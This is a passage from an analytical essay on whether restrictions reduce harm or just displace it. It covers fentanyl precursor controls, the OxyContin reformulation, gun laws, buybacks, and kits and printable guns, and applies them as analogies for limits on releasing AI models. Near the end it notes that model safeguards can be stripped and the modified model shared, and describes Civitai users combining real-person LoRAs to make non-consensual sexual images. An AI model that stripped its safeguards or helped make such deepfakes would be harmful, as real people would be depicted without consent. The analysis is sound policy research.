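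That calculation assumes that purity fell because of a shortage. Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* objects that drugs can get weaker without becoming scarcer, and that people who post on Reddit don't represent fentanyl users in general. Purity and deaths are also only modestly correlated. *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline* notes that Vangelov and colleagues found a correlation of 0.37, which means one accounts for about 14 percent of the variation in the other. It adds that deaths in some states peaked as early as 2021, well before the proposed supply shock.

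China's role is more doubtful than the shortage itself. The United States and China reached a formal agreement on precursors in November 2023, several months after deaths began to fall. Critics doubt that China did anything effective before June, and Reuter, a co-author of the supply-shock study, has acknowledged that little is known about what the Chinese government did. But the DEA reported in 2025 that many Mexican producers were having trouble getting key precursors and that some Chinese suppliers had become wary of selling controlled chemicals abroad, according to the Washington Examiner's *Reduced fentanyl supply likely contributed to drop in US overdoses*.

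Midgette and Reuter assess five other explanations.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Wider access to naloxone, which reverses overdoses | Pharmacies could sell it without a prescription from March 2023 | Ambulance calls involving naloxone fell by 25–30%, which suggests fewer overdoses, not just more survivors |
| Easier prescribing of buprenorphine, a treatment for addiction | Prescribers rose from 42,000 to nearly 54,000 a month | The number of patients barely changed |
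| Dealers adding xylazine, a veterinary sedative | Its presence in fentanyl powder roughly doubled, and 46 of 52 people interviewed said they had used less, changed how they took the drug or quit | The evidence is mostly from interviews |
| Pills with more consistent doses | Users are less likely to get an unexpectedly strong pill | Most fentanyl is still powder, and deaths fell before the change was widely reported |
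| Fewer people left at risk | Fentanyl had killed about 403,000 people by the end of 2023 | New York City already had many deaths in 2019, but the number doubled by 2022 |

They think xylazine and more consistent pills may have helped, and doubt that either naloxone or buprenorphine could explain a fall of this size.

Donald Burke and Hawre Jalal, the Pittsburgh researchers who had studied carfentanil, give more weight to the pandemic. As a Cato Institute article describes their argument, disruption and changes in income pushed deaths above their long-run trend before they fell back toward it. The pandemic may also have hastened the deaths of many of the most vulnerable users. Friedman, Palamar and colleagues (2026) found in *US overdose mortality saw first drop below the Jalal-Burke exponential growth curve* that deaths in 2024 fell well below the trend, so a return to the trend can't be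 the whole explanation. Earlier deaths among vulnerable users could account for some of the additional fall. But deaths from stimulants without fentanyl didn't fall, which is hard to explain if the main cause was a general recovery from the pandemic.

A fentanyl shortage therefore probably caused part of the decline, though how much is unknown. If it caused just a quarter of the fall between 2023 and 2025, it was preventing about 9,500 deaths a year by the end of that period.

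### Why some effects lasted longer

The shock of 1995 was large because a few companies supplied so much of the market. Dobkin and Nicosia concluded that it would be hard to repeat with drugs whose inputs come from many sources, in a passage that Shostack quotes in *It's hard to change a market*. The shock was brief because traffickers could turn to other distributors and to products that the law didn't yet cover. The Office of Justice Programs reports that the Swiss, Czech and Indian governments cooperated closely with the DEA, but traffickers still diverted shipments from suppliers at home and abroad. When the states restricted cold medicines a decade later, Mexican laboratories were already supplying most of the market and had little to build from scratch.

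Producers can get around a control more permanently by changing their production method than by finding a new supplier. Regulators can close the new supplier too, but closing suppliers of a chemical doesn't limit production once producers no longer need it. Midgette and Reuter (2024) cite the wide range of substitute precursors as one reason synthetic drugs are so hard to control. By that reasoning, a fentanyl shortage should have ended quickly, especially since producers can also buy precursors from India and Myanmar.

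Yet deaths were still falling almost three years after the decline began. *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling* (Jennings, 2026) reports that deaths in the year to March 2026 were 12 percent lower than in the year before, although they rose in 430 counties. Jonathan Caulkins, who also co-wrote the supply-shock study, calls the traffickers' failure to find a new source "a puzzle". He thinks later enforcement in the United States, Mexico and Canada may have prolonged the shortage. A war within the Sinaloa cartel may also have prolonged it, but that war can't have started the decline because it didn't break out until 2024. Alternatively, the shortage may already have eased, and other causes may be keeping deaths down. Reuter and his colleagues suspected as early as January 2026 that producers had found other sources, because deaths were falling more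 slowly.

Users may also move to a different drug. Nitazenes, potent opioids made from other precursors, are appearing more often in toxicology reports. Filter argues that supply disruptions usually create new harms that cancel or outweigh the benefits. It cites Australia's heroin shortage of 2000, after which methamphetamine use rose. Reuter replied that a fair reading of the Australian evidence would still show substantial benefits. In the United States, total overdose deaths have fallen along with fentanyl deaths, so any deaths from new drugs have not yet offset the decline in fentanyl deaths.

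If Chinese controls did cause the shortage, how long it lasts depends partly on China's relations with the United States. Inter-American Dialogue reports a theory that China acted because precursor makers are a tiny part of its economy and disciplining them would improve those relations. If that was the motive, worse relations could lead China to relax the controls. The University of Maryland's *New Study Finds Global Fentanyl Supply Disruption Linked to Recent Drop* notes that few countries have the regulatory capacity to enforce precursor controls on a large scale, so others may be unable to take over from China.

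## The reformulation of OxyContin

In August 2010, the American drug company Purdue Pharma replaced its painkiller OxyContin with a version that was harder to misuse. The restriction covered one product from one company and took effect across the country within days. Heroin deaths then rose sharply, and economists have tried to work out whether the change caused more deaths than it prevented.

### The new pill and the alternatives

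OxyContin contains oxycodone, an opioid similar to morphine. Because each pill releases its dose over 12 hours, it holds 10 to 80 mg of oxycodone, compared with 2.5 to 10 mg in Percocet, an ordinary painkiller. People could crush the original pill and get the whole dose at once by snorting or injecting the powder. The version introduced in 2010 is hard to crush and turns gummy instead. It still relieves pain, and the price didn't change. People could still swallow too many pills, and some found ways around the new design, but by 2014 the share of Americans who reported misusing OxyContin had fallen by about 40 percent.

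Heroin has similar effects to OxyContin, and it was cheap and increasingly easy to find. *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2018) reports that a gram of pure heroin cost more than $3,000 in 1981 and less than $500 in 2012, after adjusting for inflation. Mexican suppliers had expanded into suburbs and rural areas, where customers could order by phone and meet a driver. Heroin had also become pure enough to smoke or inhale, so new users didn't have to inject it.

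### Comparing states by earlier misuse

The old pill disappeared from every state at once, so no unaffected state could serve as a control. In *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018) compared states by their rates of OxyContin misuse between 2004 and 2009. That rate ranged from 0.26 percent of people in Illinois to 1.15 percent in Rhode Island, so the new pill should have had a larger effect in Rhode Island. Before 2010, heroin deaths in a state were almost unrelated to its rate of OxyContin misuse. From 2011, heroin deaths rose faster in the states where misuse had been common.

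The table gives the estimated effect by 2013 of an earlier misuse rate that was one percentage point higher. One point is slightly more than the gap between Illinois and Rhode Island. The ranges are approximate 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Deaths involving | Change per 100,000 people | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Heroin | +2.5 | 0.4 to 4.6 |
| Oxycodone and similar opioids | −2.4 | −5.7 to 0.9 |
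| Fentanyl and other synthetic opioids | +0.6 | 0.0 to 1.3 |
| Any opioid, including heroin | +1.4 | −2.8 to 5.6 |
| Any drug | +1.3 | −4.2 to 6.9 |

Alpert and colleagues conclude that the reformulation shifted deaths from one drug to another without reducing the total. The increase in heroin deaths is well supported, but the effect on total deaths is much less certain, because the range for all drugs includes both a large fall and a large rise.

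They also estimate that the reformulation caused as much as 80 percent of the national growth in heroin deaths. The heroin death rate doubled between 2010 and 2013, and they calculate that it would have risen by only 21 percent without the reformulation. They got that figure by extrapolating to a hypothetical state where nobody had misused OxyContin.

### Dating the change

Evans and colleagues looked for the month when the trend in heroin deaths changed. For each month from 2009 to 2011, they fitted one curve to the data before it and another to the data after it, then picked the month where the two trends differed most clearly. That was September 2010, the month after the reformulation. Oxycodone shipments stopped rising in the same quarter. None of the seven other opioids they checked showed a significant downturn then, which makes a general crackdown on painkillers an unlikely explanation.

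They then divided the states into four groups, according to whether oxycodone shipments and heroin deaths had been above or below the median before 2010. They used earlier heroin deaths as a sign of how easy heroin was to get. The table shows how much the monthly growth in each death rate changed after August 2010, in deaths per 100 million people. The first two columns of results use data to 2012.

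| Oxycodone supply | Heroin availability | Heroin | Other opioids | Combined, to 2012 | Combined, to 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | +0.8 | −5.4 | −4.5 | +0.3 |
| High | Low | +2.4 | −9.6 | −7.5 | −3.6 |
| Low | High | +1.0 | −5.6 | −4.4 | +0.1 |
| High | High | +4.9 | −3.5 | +1.0 | +4.8 |

Up to 2012, growth in combined deaths slowed in every group except the one with plenty of both heroin and oxycodone. The reformulation may therefore have saved lives at first where heroin was scarce. But growth in other opioid deaths also slowed considerably in states with little oxycodone, so the new pill probably wasn't the only cause. When the researchers added data for 2013 and 2014, as fentanyl was spreading, the slowdown disappeared in two groups and was no longer statistically significant in the third.

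Evans and colleagues found no statistically significant change in the national trend for combined heroin and opioid deaths. They summarise this as a heroin death replacing each opioid death prevented, which is more precise than their evidence allows. The result is also consistent with a modest rise or fall in total deaths.

### Effects up to 2017

Powell and Pacula (2020) extended the state comparison to 2017 in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* and found a much worse result. Each extra percentage point of earlier OxyContin misuse now predicted 20.4 more overdose deaths per 100,000 people. Most of these additional deaths involved synthetic opioids.

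Cocaine deaths also rose faster in these states, but only those that involved synthetic opioids as well. Powell and Pacula infer that former OxyContin users enlarged the illegal market, that suppliers met the extra demand by using fentanyl as a cheap filler, and that fentanyl then got into other drugs. If so, the reformulation harmed people who had never misused OxyContin.

They estimate that the reformulation raised the national overdose rate by 1.7 deaths per 100,000 people in 2013, or 14 percent, and by 11.6 in 2017, more than doubling it. The 2017 figure is doubtful. Comparing states can show where deaths rose most, but the national estimate also assumes that without earlier OxyContin misuse, the country would have escaped most of the fentanyl crisis. Fentanyl is cheap and potent, so traffickers might have brought it in anyway. In that case the reformulation would help explain why some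 states suffered more than others, but it would account for much less of the national total than estimated.

The type of heroin may matter too. Dealers mostly sold white powder east of the Mississippi and black tar west of it. If powder was easier to mix with fentanyl, some of the difference between states could have nothing to do with OxyContin.

### Other explanations for the rise in heroin deaths

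Heroin was already spreading before 2010. Deaths had risen slightly since 2007, and *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* cites research that dates the switch from pills to heroin to before the reformulation. But a growing supply can't easily explain why deaths suddenly accelerated in September 2010. Heroin prices fell slightly between 2010 and 2012, but Evans and colleagues calculate that this could explain the rise in deaths only if the elasticity of demand were beyond −15. Alpert and colleagues also found that price changes were unrelated to earlier OxyContin misuse. More likely, cheap heroin made switching possible and the reformulation gave people a reason to switch.

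A stronger challenge is that people could still crush generic oxycodone. Zhang and Guth (2021), in *The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited*, used newly released records that identify the maker of every pain pill sold. OxyContin accounted for 3 percent of oxycodone pills sold from 2006 to 2012, or about 20 percent after adjusting for strength. In metropolitan areas with high OxyContin misuse, generic oxycodone replaced about 68 percent of the lost OxyContin sales.

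When Zhang and Guth accounted for both products, earlier exposure to generic oxycodone predicted the later rise in heroin deaths, but exposure to OxyContin didn't. When they left generics out, they got the same result as the earlier studies. They conclude that the reformulation had no overall effect on deaths from heroin or opioids.

The earlier studies only partly resolve this. Alpert and colleagues adjusted for misuse of painkillers in general, but that category includes many drugs besides generic oxycodone. Some of their checks used total oxycodone shipments, most of which were generic by then, and Evans and colleagues used the same measure to group states. Powell and Pacula later obtained figures for OxyContin alone and found a broadly similar but noisier pattern. Zhang and Guth's measure has a different weakness, because they had to estimate local misuse by combining local sales with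 state surveys.

If Zhang and Guth are right, something else must have moved users of generic oxycodone to heroin, possibly the wider effort to reduce prescribing. *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments* (Lundstrom, Dai and colleagues, 2024) found that the rise of heroin and fentanyl in West Virginia's opioid deaths fitted the peak in total pill shipments, in the third quarter of 2011, better than the reformulation a year earlier. Because the two events were so close together, the better fit is only modest evidence about which was the cause.

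Florida's crackdown on "pill mills", clinics that prescribed and sold opioids on the spot, came at about the same time. Its strongest measures took effect in the second half of 2011. From August 2010 to the end of 2014, heroin deaths rose 4.5-fold in the states whose residents probably used these clinics and 3.5-fold in the others, so the crackdown can't explain most of the increase.

These other explanations would weaken the case against the new pill more than they would weaken the displacement argument. If people turned to heroin because doctors prescribed less or clinics closed, a restriction would still have moved them to a more dangerous drug.

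### Displacement and danger in numbers

The state comparison gives a rough value for *d* × *k*, the ratio of harm added to harm prevented. By 2013, each extra percentage point of earlier misuse was associated with 3.1 more deaths involving heroin or synthetic opioids and 2.4 fewer involving oxycodone and similar drugs. That makes *d* × *k* about 1.3, which would mean total harm rose. The calculation counts some deaths twice because many of the people who died had taken several drugs. The estimate of deaths prevented is also very imprecise.

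Evans and colleagues report annual death rates of 0.15 percent for people who misuse painkillers and 0.5 percent for heroin users. These rates give a separate estimate of the danger ratio *k*, with heroin about 3.3 times as deadly. If no one switched to any drug other than heroin, the gain would disappear once 30 percent of the stopped OxyContin use moved to heroin.

The displacement rate *d* is harder to measure. In a survey of OxyContin users in drug treatment that Alpert and colleagues cite, 33 percent had replaced it with other drugs and only 3 percent had stopped using drugs. Among those who had given up OxyContin, *d* was therefore about 0.9. About 70 percent of the switchers had chosen heroin. If the drugs the rest chose were as dangerous as OxyContin, the average *k* was 2.6 and *dk* was about 2.4. But a survey of people in treatment misses those who quit without help and probably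 includes too many heroin users.

Another estimate, based on the sales records, assumes that 68 percent of the stopped OxyContin use moved to generic oxycodone, which was equally dangerous. The table shows how the result depends on what happened to the remaining 32 percent. The last column assumes that fentanyl doubled the death rate among heroin users.

| Share that moved to heroin | *d* | Average *k* | *dk* | *dk* with fentanyl |
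|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 10% | 0.78 | 1.30 | 1.01 | 1.35 |
| 20% | 0.88 | 1.53 | 1.35 | 2.01 |
| 32% | 1.00 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 2.81 |

Because so many people switched to generics, about one in ten moving to heroin was enough to cancel the benefit. After fentanyl arrived, one in twenty would have been enough. The true *k* could be lower, since people who crushed high-dose pills were probably in more danger than the average painkiller misuser, or higher, since people new to heroin may be more likely to overdose.

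### People who had not yet started

All these calculations cover only people who were already misusing OxyContin. The new pill could also have stopped others from starting, and that benefit would grow over time as fewer new users replaced those who quit or died. A study that ends after three years would miss most of it.

Powell and Pacula looked for this benefit in records of people entering drug treatment for the first time. If fewer people were becoming addicted, first admissions should have fallen in the states where OxyContin misuse had been most common. Instead they rose faster there, both for heroin and for opioids overall. This result is discouraging, but first admissions aren't a direct test of prevention, because people often seek treatment years after they start misusing drugs. Someone who began misusing OxyContin in 2008, moved to heroin in 2011 and sought help in 2014 would count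 as a first admission, although the new pill came too late to prevent the addiction.

Evans and colleagues estimate that the reformulation might eventually prevent about 120 overdose deaths a year, after the effects on existing users have passed. They warn that this could take a decade or more, since fatal heroin overdoses happen, on average, five to ten years after a person starts using the drug. Powell and Pacula's estimate for 2017 amounts to roughly 38,000 additional deaths. Even if the true figure was a tenth of that, the long-run benefit would take about 30 years to offset the additional deaths in 2017.

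Alpert and colleagues suggest that measures like the reformulation may work better in countries whose opioid problems are just emerging, because there are fewer existing users to switch to heroin and more potential users to protect.

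## Gun laws, buybacks and home-made guns

Studies of gun laws can test MacCarthy's comparison between gun control and a ban on unsafe models. People can get around a gun law by buying a gun where laws are weaker, using a different weapon, or making a gun at home. Making a gun from a digital file is the closest physical parallel to downloading a model, but researchers know much more about cross-border sales and switches to other weapons than about home-made guns.

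### Guns from across the border

Mexico has strict gun laws. Citizens can't own high-calibre guns, and the only legal gun shop belongs to the defence ministry. The four American states that border Mexico had 7,240 licensed gun dealers in 2010. Mexican authorities asked the United States to trace about a quarter of the guns they seized, and around 90 percent of those were American.

Those American guns became more dangerous in September 2004, when a ten-year federal ban on assault weapons, mainly semi-automatic rifles with military features, expired. California kept its own ban, while Texas, Arizona and New Mexico had none. In *Cross-Border Spillover*, Dube, Dube and García-Ponce (2013) treated this as a natural experiment and compared Mexican municipalities near California with those near the other three states from 2002 to 2006.

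Homicides stayed level along California's stretch of the border and rose sharply along the rest. After adjusting for incomes, migration and the drug trade, the researchers estimated that homicides rose 60 percent more at the crossings into the other three states than 100 miles away. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 12 to 128 percent. The central estimate implies 238 more deaths a year within 100 miles of the border, or 21 percent of all homicides there. Nearly all of these deaths involved guns. The Mexican army also seized more rifles near the same crossings, but not significantly more handguns, which fits the change in the law.

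If Mexican gangs could have replaced American assault weapons from other sources during the ban, ending it would have made little difference, so the displacement rate *d* must have been well below 1. California's ban also seems to have kept protecting nearby Mexican towns, even though Arizona's gun shops were just across the state line.

Moving guns is expensive, which helps explain this. Dube and colleagues cite a report that a $125 handgun from San Diego sold for three times as much in Tijuana, just across the border, and for $500 or more further south. Smugglers usually drove one to three guns across at a time to avoid notice. To get a rifle from Arizona to Tijuana, they had to either break California's law against transporting assault weapons or cross a rival cartel's territory.

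The start of the ban in 1994 had no detectable effect on homicides in Mexico. Dube and colleagues think this is because informal deals between traffickers and the long-ruling party were still limiting violence then. By 2004, competitive elections had upset many of those deals. The researchers estimate that the end of the ban would have caused 118 additional deaths a year if every municipality near the border had had average political competition, and 444 if competition had been one standard deviation higher.

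They also acknowledge a simpler explanation, which is that guns last for decades. A ban on new sales reduces the number in circulation only slowly, while lifting the ban can increase it quickly. Model weights don't wear out, so a limit on new releases would leave every earlier model in circulation.

Guns also move between American states. Knight (2013), in *State Gun Policy and Cross-State Externalities*, used police traces of crime guns and found that they tended to flow from states with weak gun laws to states with strict ones, mostly between nearby states. *Firearm laws and illegal firearm flow between US states* (2020) found that each additional 1,000 km between two states reduced the flow by 65 percent, and that pairs of adjacent states had about 2.5 times as many transfers as other pairs.

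New York is a common example of a strict state with this problem. According to Vital City's *New York's Iron Pipeline Problem*, a group of states along a well-known smuggling route supplied 40 percent of the crime guns police recovered in New York State in 2021.

Such figures don't measure displacement, though people often cite them as proof that strict state laws fail. A successful law can easily raise the share of crime guns that come from other states. Suppose a state has 1,000 crime guns, 800 from local dealers and 200 from elsewhere. A strict law cuts the local guns to 300, and smugglers bring in 200 more. The out-of-state share rises from 20 to 57 percent, but only 200 guns replaced the 500 that the law stopped, so *d* is 0.4 and the state has 30 percent fewer crime guns.

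Smuggling also makes guns more expensive. Dube and colleagues cite mark-ups of 300 to 600 percent on guns that traffickers bought in Georgia or Virginia and sold illegally in New York. The number of buyers this deters depends on the elasticity of demand, and there is no good estimate for criminals. In a 2002 study, Bice and Hemley estimated the elasticity for new handguns at −2 to −3, but legal buyers can wait or buy a used gun instead, so they probably respond more to price than criminals do. Even at an elasticity of −0.5, quadrupling the price would halve purchases. Someone who downloads a foreign model instead of an American one pays no such mark-up.

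### Arms embargoes

An international arms embargo is in some ways a closer parallel to a limit on model releases, because it binds suppliers in countries that enforce it and leaves other suppliers free to sell. In a 2013 study of arms exports from 1981 to 2004, Jennifer Erickson found that governments, on average, restrained their sales to countries under embargo. This shows that embargoes change the behaviour of legal exporters, but not how much illegal sellers made up for the lost sales.

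In *Detecting Illegal Arms Trade* (2010), Stefano DellaVigna and Eliana La Ferrara used share prices to look for illegal arms sales. A sudden outbreak of fighting in an embargoed country is good news for shareholders of a company that secretly sells arms there, but neutral or bad news if the company obeys the embargo, because the fighting delays the return of legal sales. Across all the companies they studied, share prices showed no significant reaction to such outbreaks. But prices rose for companies based in countries where illegal sales carried less legal and reputational risk.

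This is some of the best evidence for the claim that restricted business goes to less careful suppliers. It doesn't show that the embargoes failed, because share prices don't measure how many weapons the companies sold or how many the embargoes stopped.

Weapons can also pass through a neighbouring country. In 2000, UN investigators reported that 68 tonnes of Ukrainian arms went to Burkina Faso, whose government had certified that it would be the final user. Aircraft then took the arms to Liberia, which was under embargo, and rebels in Sierra Leone received some of them. The scheme needed aircraft, false paperwork and a cooperative government, so it was much harder than an ordinary purchase, but a buyer with enough money could arrange it.

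### Australia's ban and buyback

In April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Australia's federal and state governments responded with the National Firearms Agreement, which banned semi-automatic rifles and semi-automatic and pump-action shotguns. They bought the newly illegal guns at market prices and destroyed them. Owners of other guns now needed a licence, a good reason other than self-defence, and a separate permit for each purchase.

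The governments collected about 650,000 guns, roughly a fifth of the national total. Surveys suggest the share of households with a gun fell from 15 percent in 1992 to 8 percent in 2000. One estimate put compliance at about 50 percent in New South Wales and Queensland and 90 percent in Tasmania.

Australians who gave up a banned gun could have switched to another type. *Do Gun Buybacks Save Lives?* (Leigh and Neill, 2010) reports deaths by type of gun for the six years before 1996 and for 1998 to 2003.

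| Cause of death | Type of gun | 1990–95 | 1998–2003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | Rifle or shotgun | 1,891 | 998 | −893 |
| Suicide | Handgun | 118 | 153 | +35 |
| Suicide | Other or unspecified | 675 | 242 | −433 |
| Homicide | Rifle or shotgun | 242 | 112 | −130 |
| Homicide | Handgun | 34 | 64 | +30 |
| Homicide | Other or unspecified | 180 | 131 | −49 |

If the law caused the whole fall in long-gun deaths, and every additional handgun death replaced one of them, *d* was 0.04 for suicides and 0.23 for homicides. The higher figure for homicides makes sense, because someone planning a crime has more reason to look for another gun and may already know an illegal seller. These values are rough, since gun deaths were already falling and the records often don't specify the type of gun.

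Replacing a banned gun with a similar one was difficult. Australia had no manufacturers selling to the public, so new guns had to come through customs. Handguns were already tightly controlled. Imports fell from an average of about 50,000 guns a year before the ban to 30,000 afterwards. Even if all 30,000 had gone to private owners each year, rebuilding the stock would have taken more than 20 years.

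American cities that buy back guns have had much less success. *Have U.S. Gun Buyback Programs Misfired?* found no evidence that these programmes reduced gun crime, and its estimates rule out a fall of more than 1.1 percent in the following year. Leigh and Neill repeat three reasons the economist Steven Levitt gave for expecting this: owners give up the guns they are least likely to use in a crime, the programmes are small, and anyone who wants another gun can easily buy one.

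### Deaths by other means

A ban could also fail if people killed themselves or others by other means instead. Leigh and Neill tested this by comparing Australian states and territories. Tasmanians handed in 7,302 guns per 100,000 people, compared with 1,698 in the Australian Capital Territory, mostly because gun ownership was already different. If the law saved lives, deaths should have fallen most where people handed in the most guns.

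Gun suicides fell more in states that handed in more guns. In the simplest version of the analysis, a buyback of the national average size reduced them by 74 percent, or 376 deaths a year, and the lower end of the confidence interval was a fall of about a third. More detailed versions gave reductions of 45 to 78 percent. Gun homicides followed the same pattern, but there were so few homicides that the result could be due to chance.

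The effect on total suicides is much harder to determine. In the simple analysis, the central estimate is a rise of 348 a year in suicides by other means, which would make *d* 0.93 and cancel almost all the benefit. But the confidence interval runs from 935 fewer to 1,631 more, so the data are consistent with complete displacement, no displacement, or a large diffusion of benefits. Australia had about four times as many suicides without guns as with them, so ordinary variation in non-gun suicides can hide a change in gun suicides.

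Leigh and Neill think complete substitution is unlikely because suicides by other means didn't rise noticeably in the high-buyback states until after 2002, and the later rise was two to five times as large as the fall in gun suicides. Substitution by people who would have used a gun in 1998 can't explain an increase six years later, let alone one that large. A change in how officials recorded suicides might explain the rise. This argument makes complete substitution less likely, but it doesn't give a reliable value for *d*.

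National trends are also hard to interpret. *Association between gun law reforms and intentional firearm deaths in Australia, 1979-2013* (Chapman, Alpers and Jones, 2016) compared the years before and after the law.

| Deaths | Average annual change, 1979–96 | Average annual change, 1997–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| All gun deaths | −3.0% | −4.9% |
| Suicides and homicides without guns | +2.1% | −1.4% |

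Gun deaths fell faster after the law, and deaths by other means began falling instead of rising, so Chapman and colleagues found no evidence that people had switched methods. But the trend for deaths by other means improved more, by 3.5 percentage points a year compared with 1.9 points for gun deaths. Something unrelated to guns, such as better mental health care, could have improved both trends. The researchers concluded that they couldn't tell whether the law had caused the faster fall in gun deaths.

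Researchers disagree about what would have happened without the law. *Australia's 1996 gun law reforms*, an earlier paper by Chapman and other colleagues, reported that gun suicides and gun homicides fell at least twice as fast after the law as before it. Baker and McPhedran (2007), in *Gun Laws and Sudden Death*, predicted later deaths from the trends before the law and found that homicides were not significantly lower than predicted. *The Effect of the Australian National Firearms Agreement on Suicide and Homicide* (2018) found no additional fall in gun suicides among women, and a less favourable trend among men after the law than before it.

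These studies share a problem because a death rate can't keep falling by the same amount each year without reaching zero. If a rate drops from 4 to 3 to 2 per 100,000, a straight line predicts 1 and then 0, and no law could reduce deaths below that. Assuming a constant percentage decline avoids this problem, but researchers can't know that the decline would have continued. Leigh and Neill avoid guessing the national trend by comparing states over the same years, though they have only eight states and territories to compare.

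Ramchand and Saunders reviewed the research for the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, in *The Effects of the 1996 National Firearms Agreement in Australia*. They judged the strongest evidence consistent with reductions in gun suicides, mass shootings and killings of women, but noted that such deaths were already declining before 1996. Their assessment seems about right. The law probably reduced gun suicides, but its effect on total suicides remains uncertain.

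The most striking change was in mass shootings. Chapman and colleagues counted 13 shootings with at least five victims between 1979 and 1996, and none from 1997 to May 2016. If such shootings were independent and had continued at the earlier rate, the chance of none in that period would have been about one in a million. They aren't independent, because mass shootings can inspire imitators, but luck is still a poor explanation. But in 2018 a man shot six members of his family in Western Australia, and in December 2025 two gunmen killed 15 people at Bondi Beach.

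Ending mass shootings entirely would have had little effect on total deaths. *Successful Public Policy* (2019) reports that they killed 117 people in the 15 years before the law, or about eight a year, when gun suicides numbered in the hundreds each year. The law seems to have worked best against a rare kind of attack that depended on rapid-fire guns, which had few good substitutes. Supporters of limits on AI model releases are also most concerned about rare catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic. If causing one requires the most capable model, a model that is nearly as good might still be a poor substitute.

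### Printable guns and kits

In May 2013, Defense Distributed, a Texas group opposed to gun control, published files for a 3D-printable plastic pistol. Users downloaded them more than 100,000 times in about two days. The US State Department then told the group to take the files down, because putting them online might count as exporting weapons without a licence. The group complied, but other people had already put copies on file-sharing sites, so the files stayed in circulation, as copies of deleted AI models often do. Enthusiasts later published better designs.

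The takedown therefore did almost nothing to keep the files from people who wanted them. Still, few home-made guns turned up in crimes over the next several years. American police submitted only about 1,600 for tracing in 2017, four years after the files came out. Printing a gun required a printer, some skill and a willingness to trust the finished gun, and most criminals could get an ordinary gun more easily.

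Home-made guns became common when companies began selling kits of nearly finished parts. Many sellers treated the kits as ordinary goods, so buyers could order them online without a background check, and the finished guns had no serial numbers. The Supreme Court later noted that someone who had never used one popular kit before built a gun from it in 21 minutes. By 2021, police were submitting more than 19,000 home-made guns a year for tracing, most of them from kits.

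In August 2022 a new federal rule began treating kits as firearms if a buyer could readily turn them into working guns. Sellers needed a licence and had to put serial numbers on the main parts and run background checks. The rule didn't ban home-made guns or remove any files. Kit makers and gun owners sued, but the Supreme Court let the government enforce the rule during the case. In March 2025 it upheld the rule by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*. The justices held that the law covers at least some kits and left open whether it covers every product the rule might reach.

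The table shows approximate figures from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), the agency that traces guns and wrote the rule.

| Year | Home-made guns submitted for tracing | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,600 | |
| 2021 | 19,300 | 85% a year on average since 2017 |
| 2022 | 25,800 | 34% |
| 2023 | 27,500 | 7% |

Growth slowed sharply after the rule, though the total didn't fall. The Associated Press, citing court documents, reported that the number had levelled off or declined in New York, Los Angeles, Philadelphia and Baltimore. This is what one would expect if the rule had worked, because guns built before 2022 would keep appearing in crimes for years. In New York State, the average time between a crime gun's first known sale and its recovery was almost nine years in 2022, according to Vital City.

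Other causes could have slowed the growth. Murders fell across the country after 2021. Several states passed their own laws on kits, and cities sued Polymer80, the best-known manufacturer. Rapid growth also tends to slow eventually, even without a new law. Because the rule took effect nationwide, there are no unaffected states for comparison. Police may have become better at recognising and reporting home-made guns, which would have hidden part of any decline.

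Some people may have moved from kits to printed guns. Police in 20 cities recovered about 30 printed guns in 2020 and more than 300 in 2024, according to Everytown, a group that campaigns for gun control. Better printers and designs could have caused much of that increase even without the rule. The number is also small compared with the tens of thousands of home-made guns that police recover nationally. If the rule stopped even a few thousand kits, printed guns had replaced only a small part of them by 2024, though they could replace more as printing gets easier.

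On this evidence, controls on kits probably reduced the supply of home-made guns even though the files remained online. The history before the rule is more convincing than the slowdown after it. For years anyone could get the files, but few people used them. Then a more convenient product made home-made guns more than ten times as common. People who oppose limits because a determined person can always find a copy overlook how many people won't take the trouble.

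Convenience should matter for AI models too. Raw weights are like the gun files because doing much with them takes suitable hardware and some skill. An app or website that runs a model with its safeguards already removed is more like a kit, and a government could act against the companies offering it without deleting every copy of the weights. But every printed gun takes time and materials to make, while one skilled person can remove a model's safeguards and share the result with everyone. Other users then only have to find and run the modified model, so the barrier is likely to be lower than for guns and to fall as software and hardware improve.

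## Civitai's removal of models of real people

In May 2025 Civitai, the most popular site for sharing image-generating AI models, banned and began deleting models that imitate real people. The removal is the most direct test so far of withdrawing open weights after publication. Copies stayed in circulation, as they did with printable gun files, but this time researchers tried to trace where some of them went.

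### Models of a particular person

Open image models such as Stable Diffusion often do a poor job of drawing a particular person. To add someone's likeness, people train a LoRA ("low-rank adaptation"), a small file of extra weights that works alongside the original model. Training changes only the extra weights, so it takes far less computing power than retraining the whole model. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that training a LoRA can take as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

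Hawkins and colleagues found almost 35,000 downloadable models of identifiable people, most of them on Civitai. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since November 2022. The subjects ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Of the models the researchers examined closely, 96 percent imitated women.

Civitai had always prohibited sexual images of real people made without their consent. But it allowed models of real people and models of sexual acts, and *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* (Maiberg, 2025) describes how users combined the two on their own computers to make such images. They then posted the images on other sites, where Civitai's rules didn't apply.

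Civitai also let users pay each other for custom work. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examined 4,847 of these paid requests from October 2023 to January 2025. Of these, 323 (about 7 percent) were for depictions of real people. A small group of users made a large share of them, so the ban's effect depended heavily on whether those users gave up.

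### The ban

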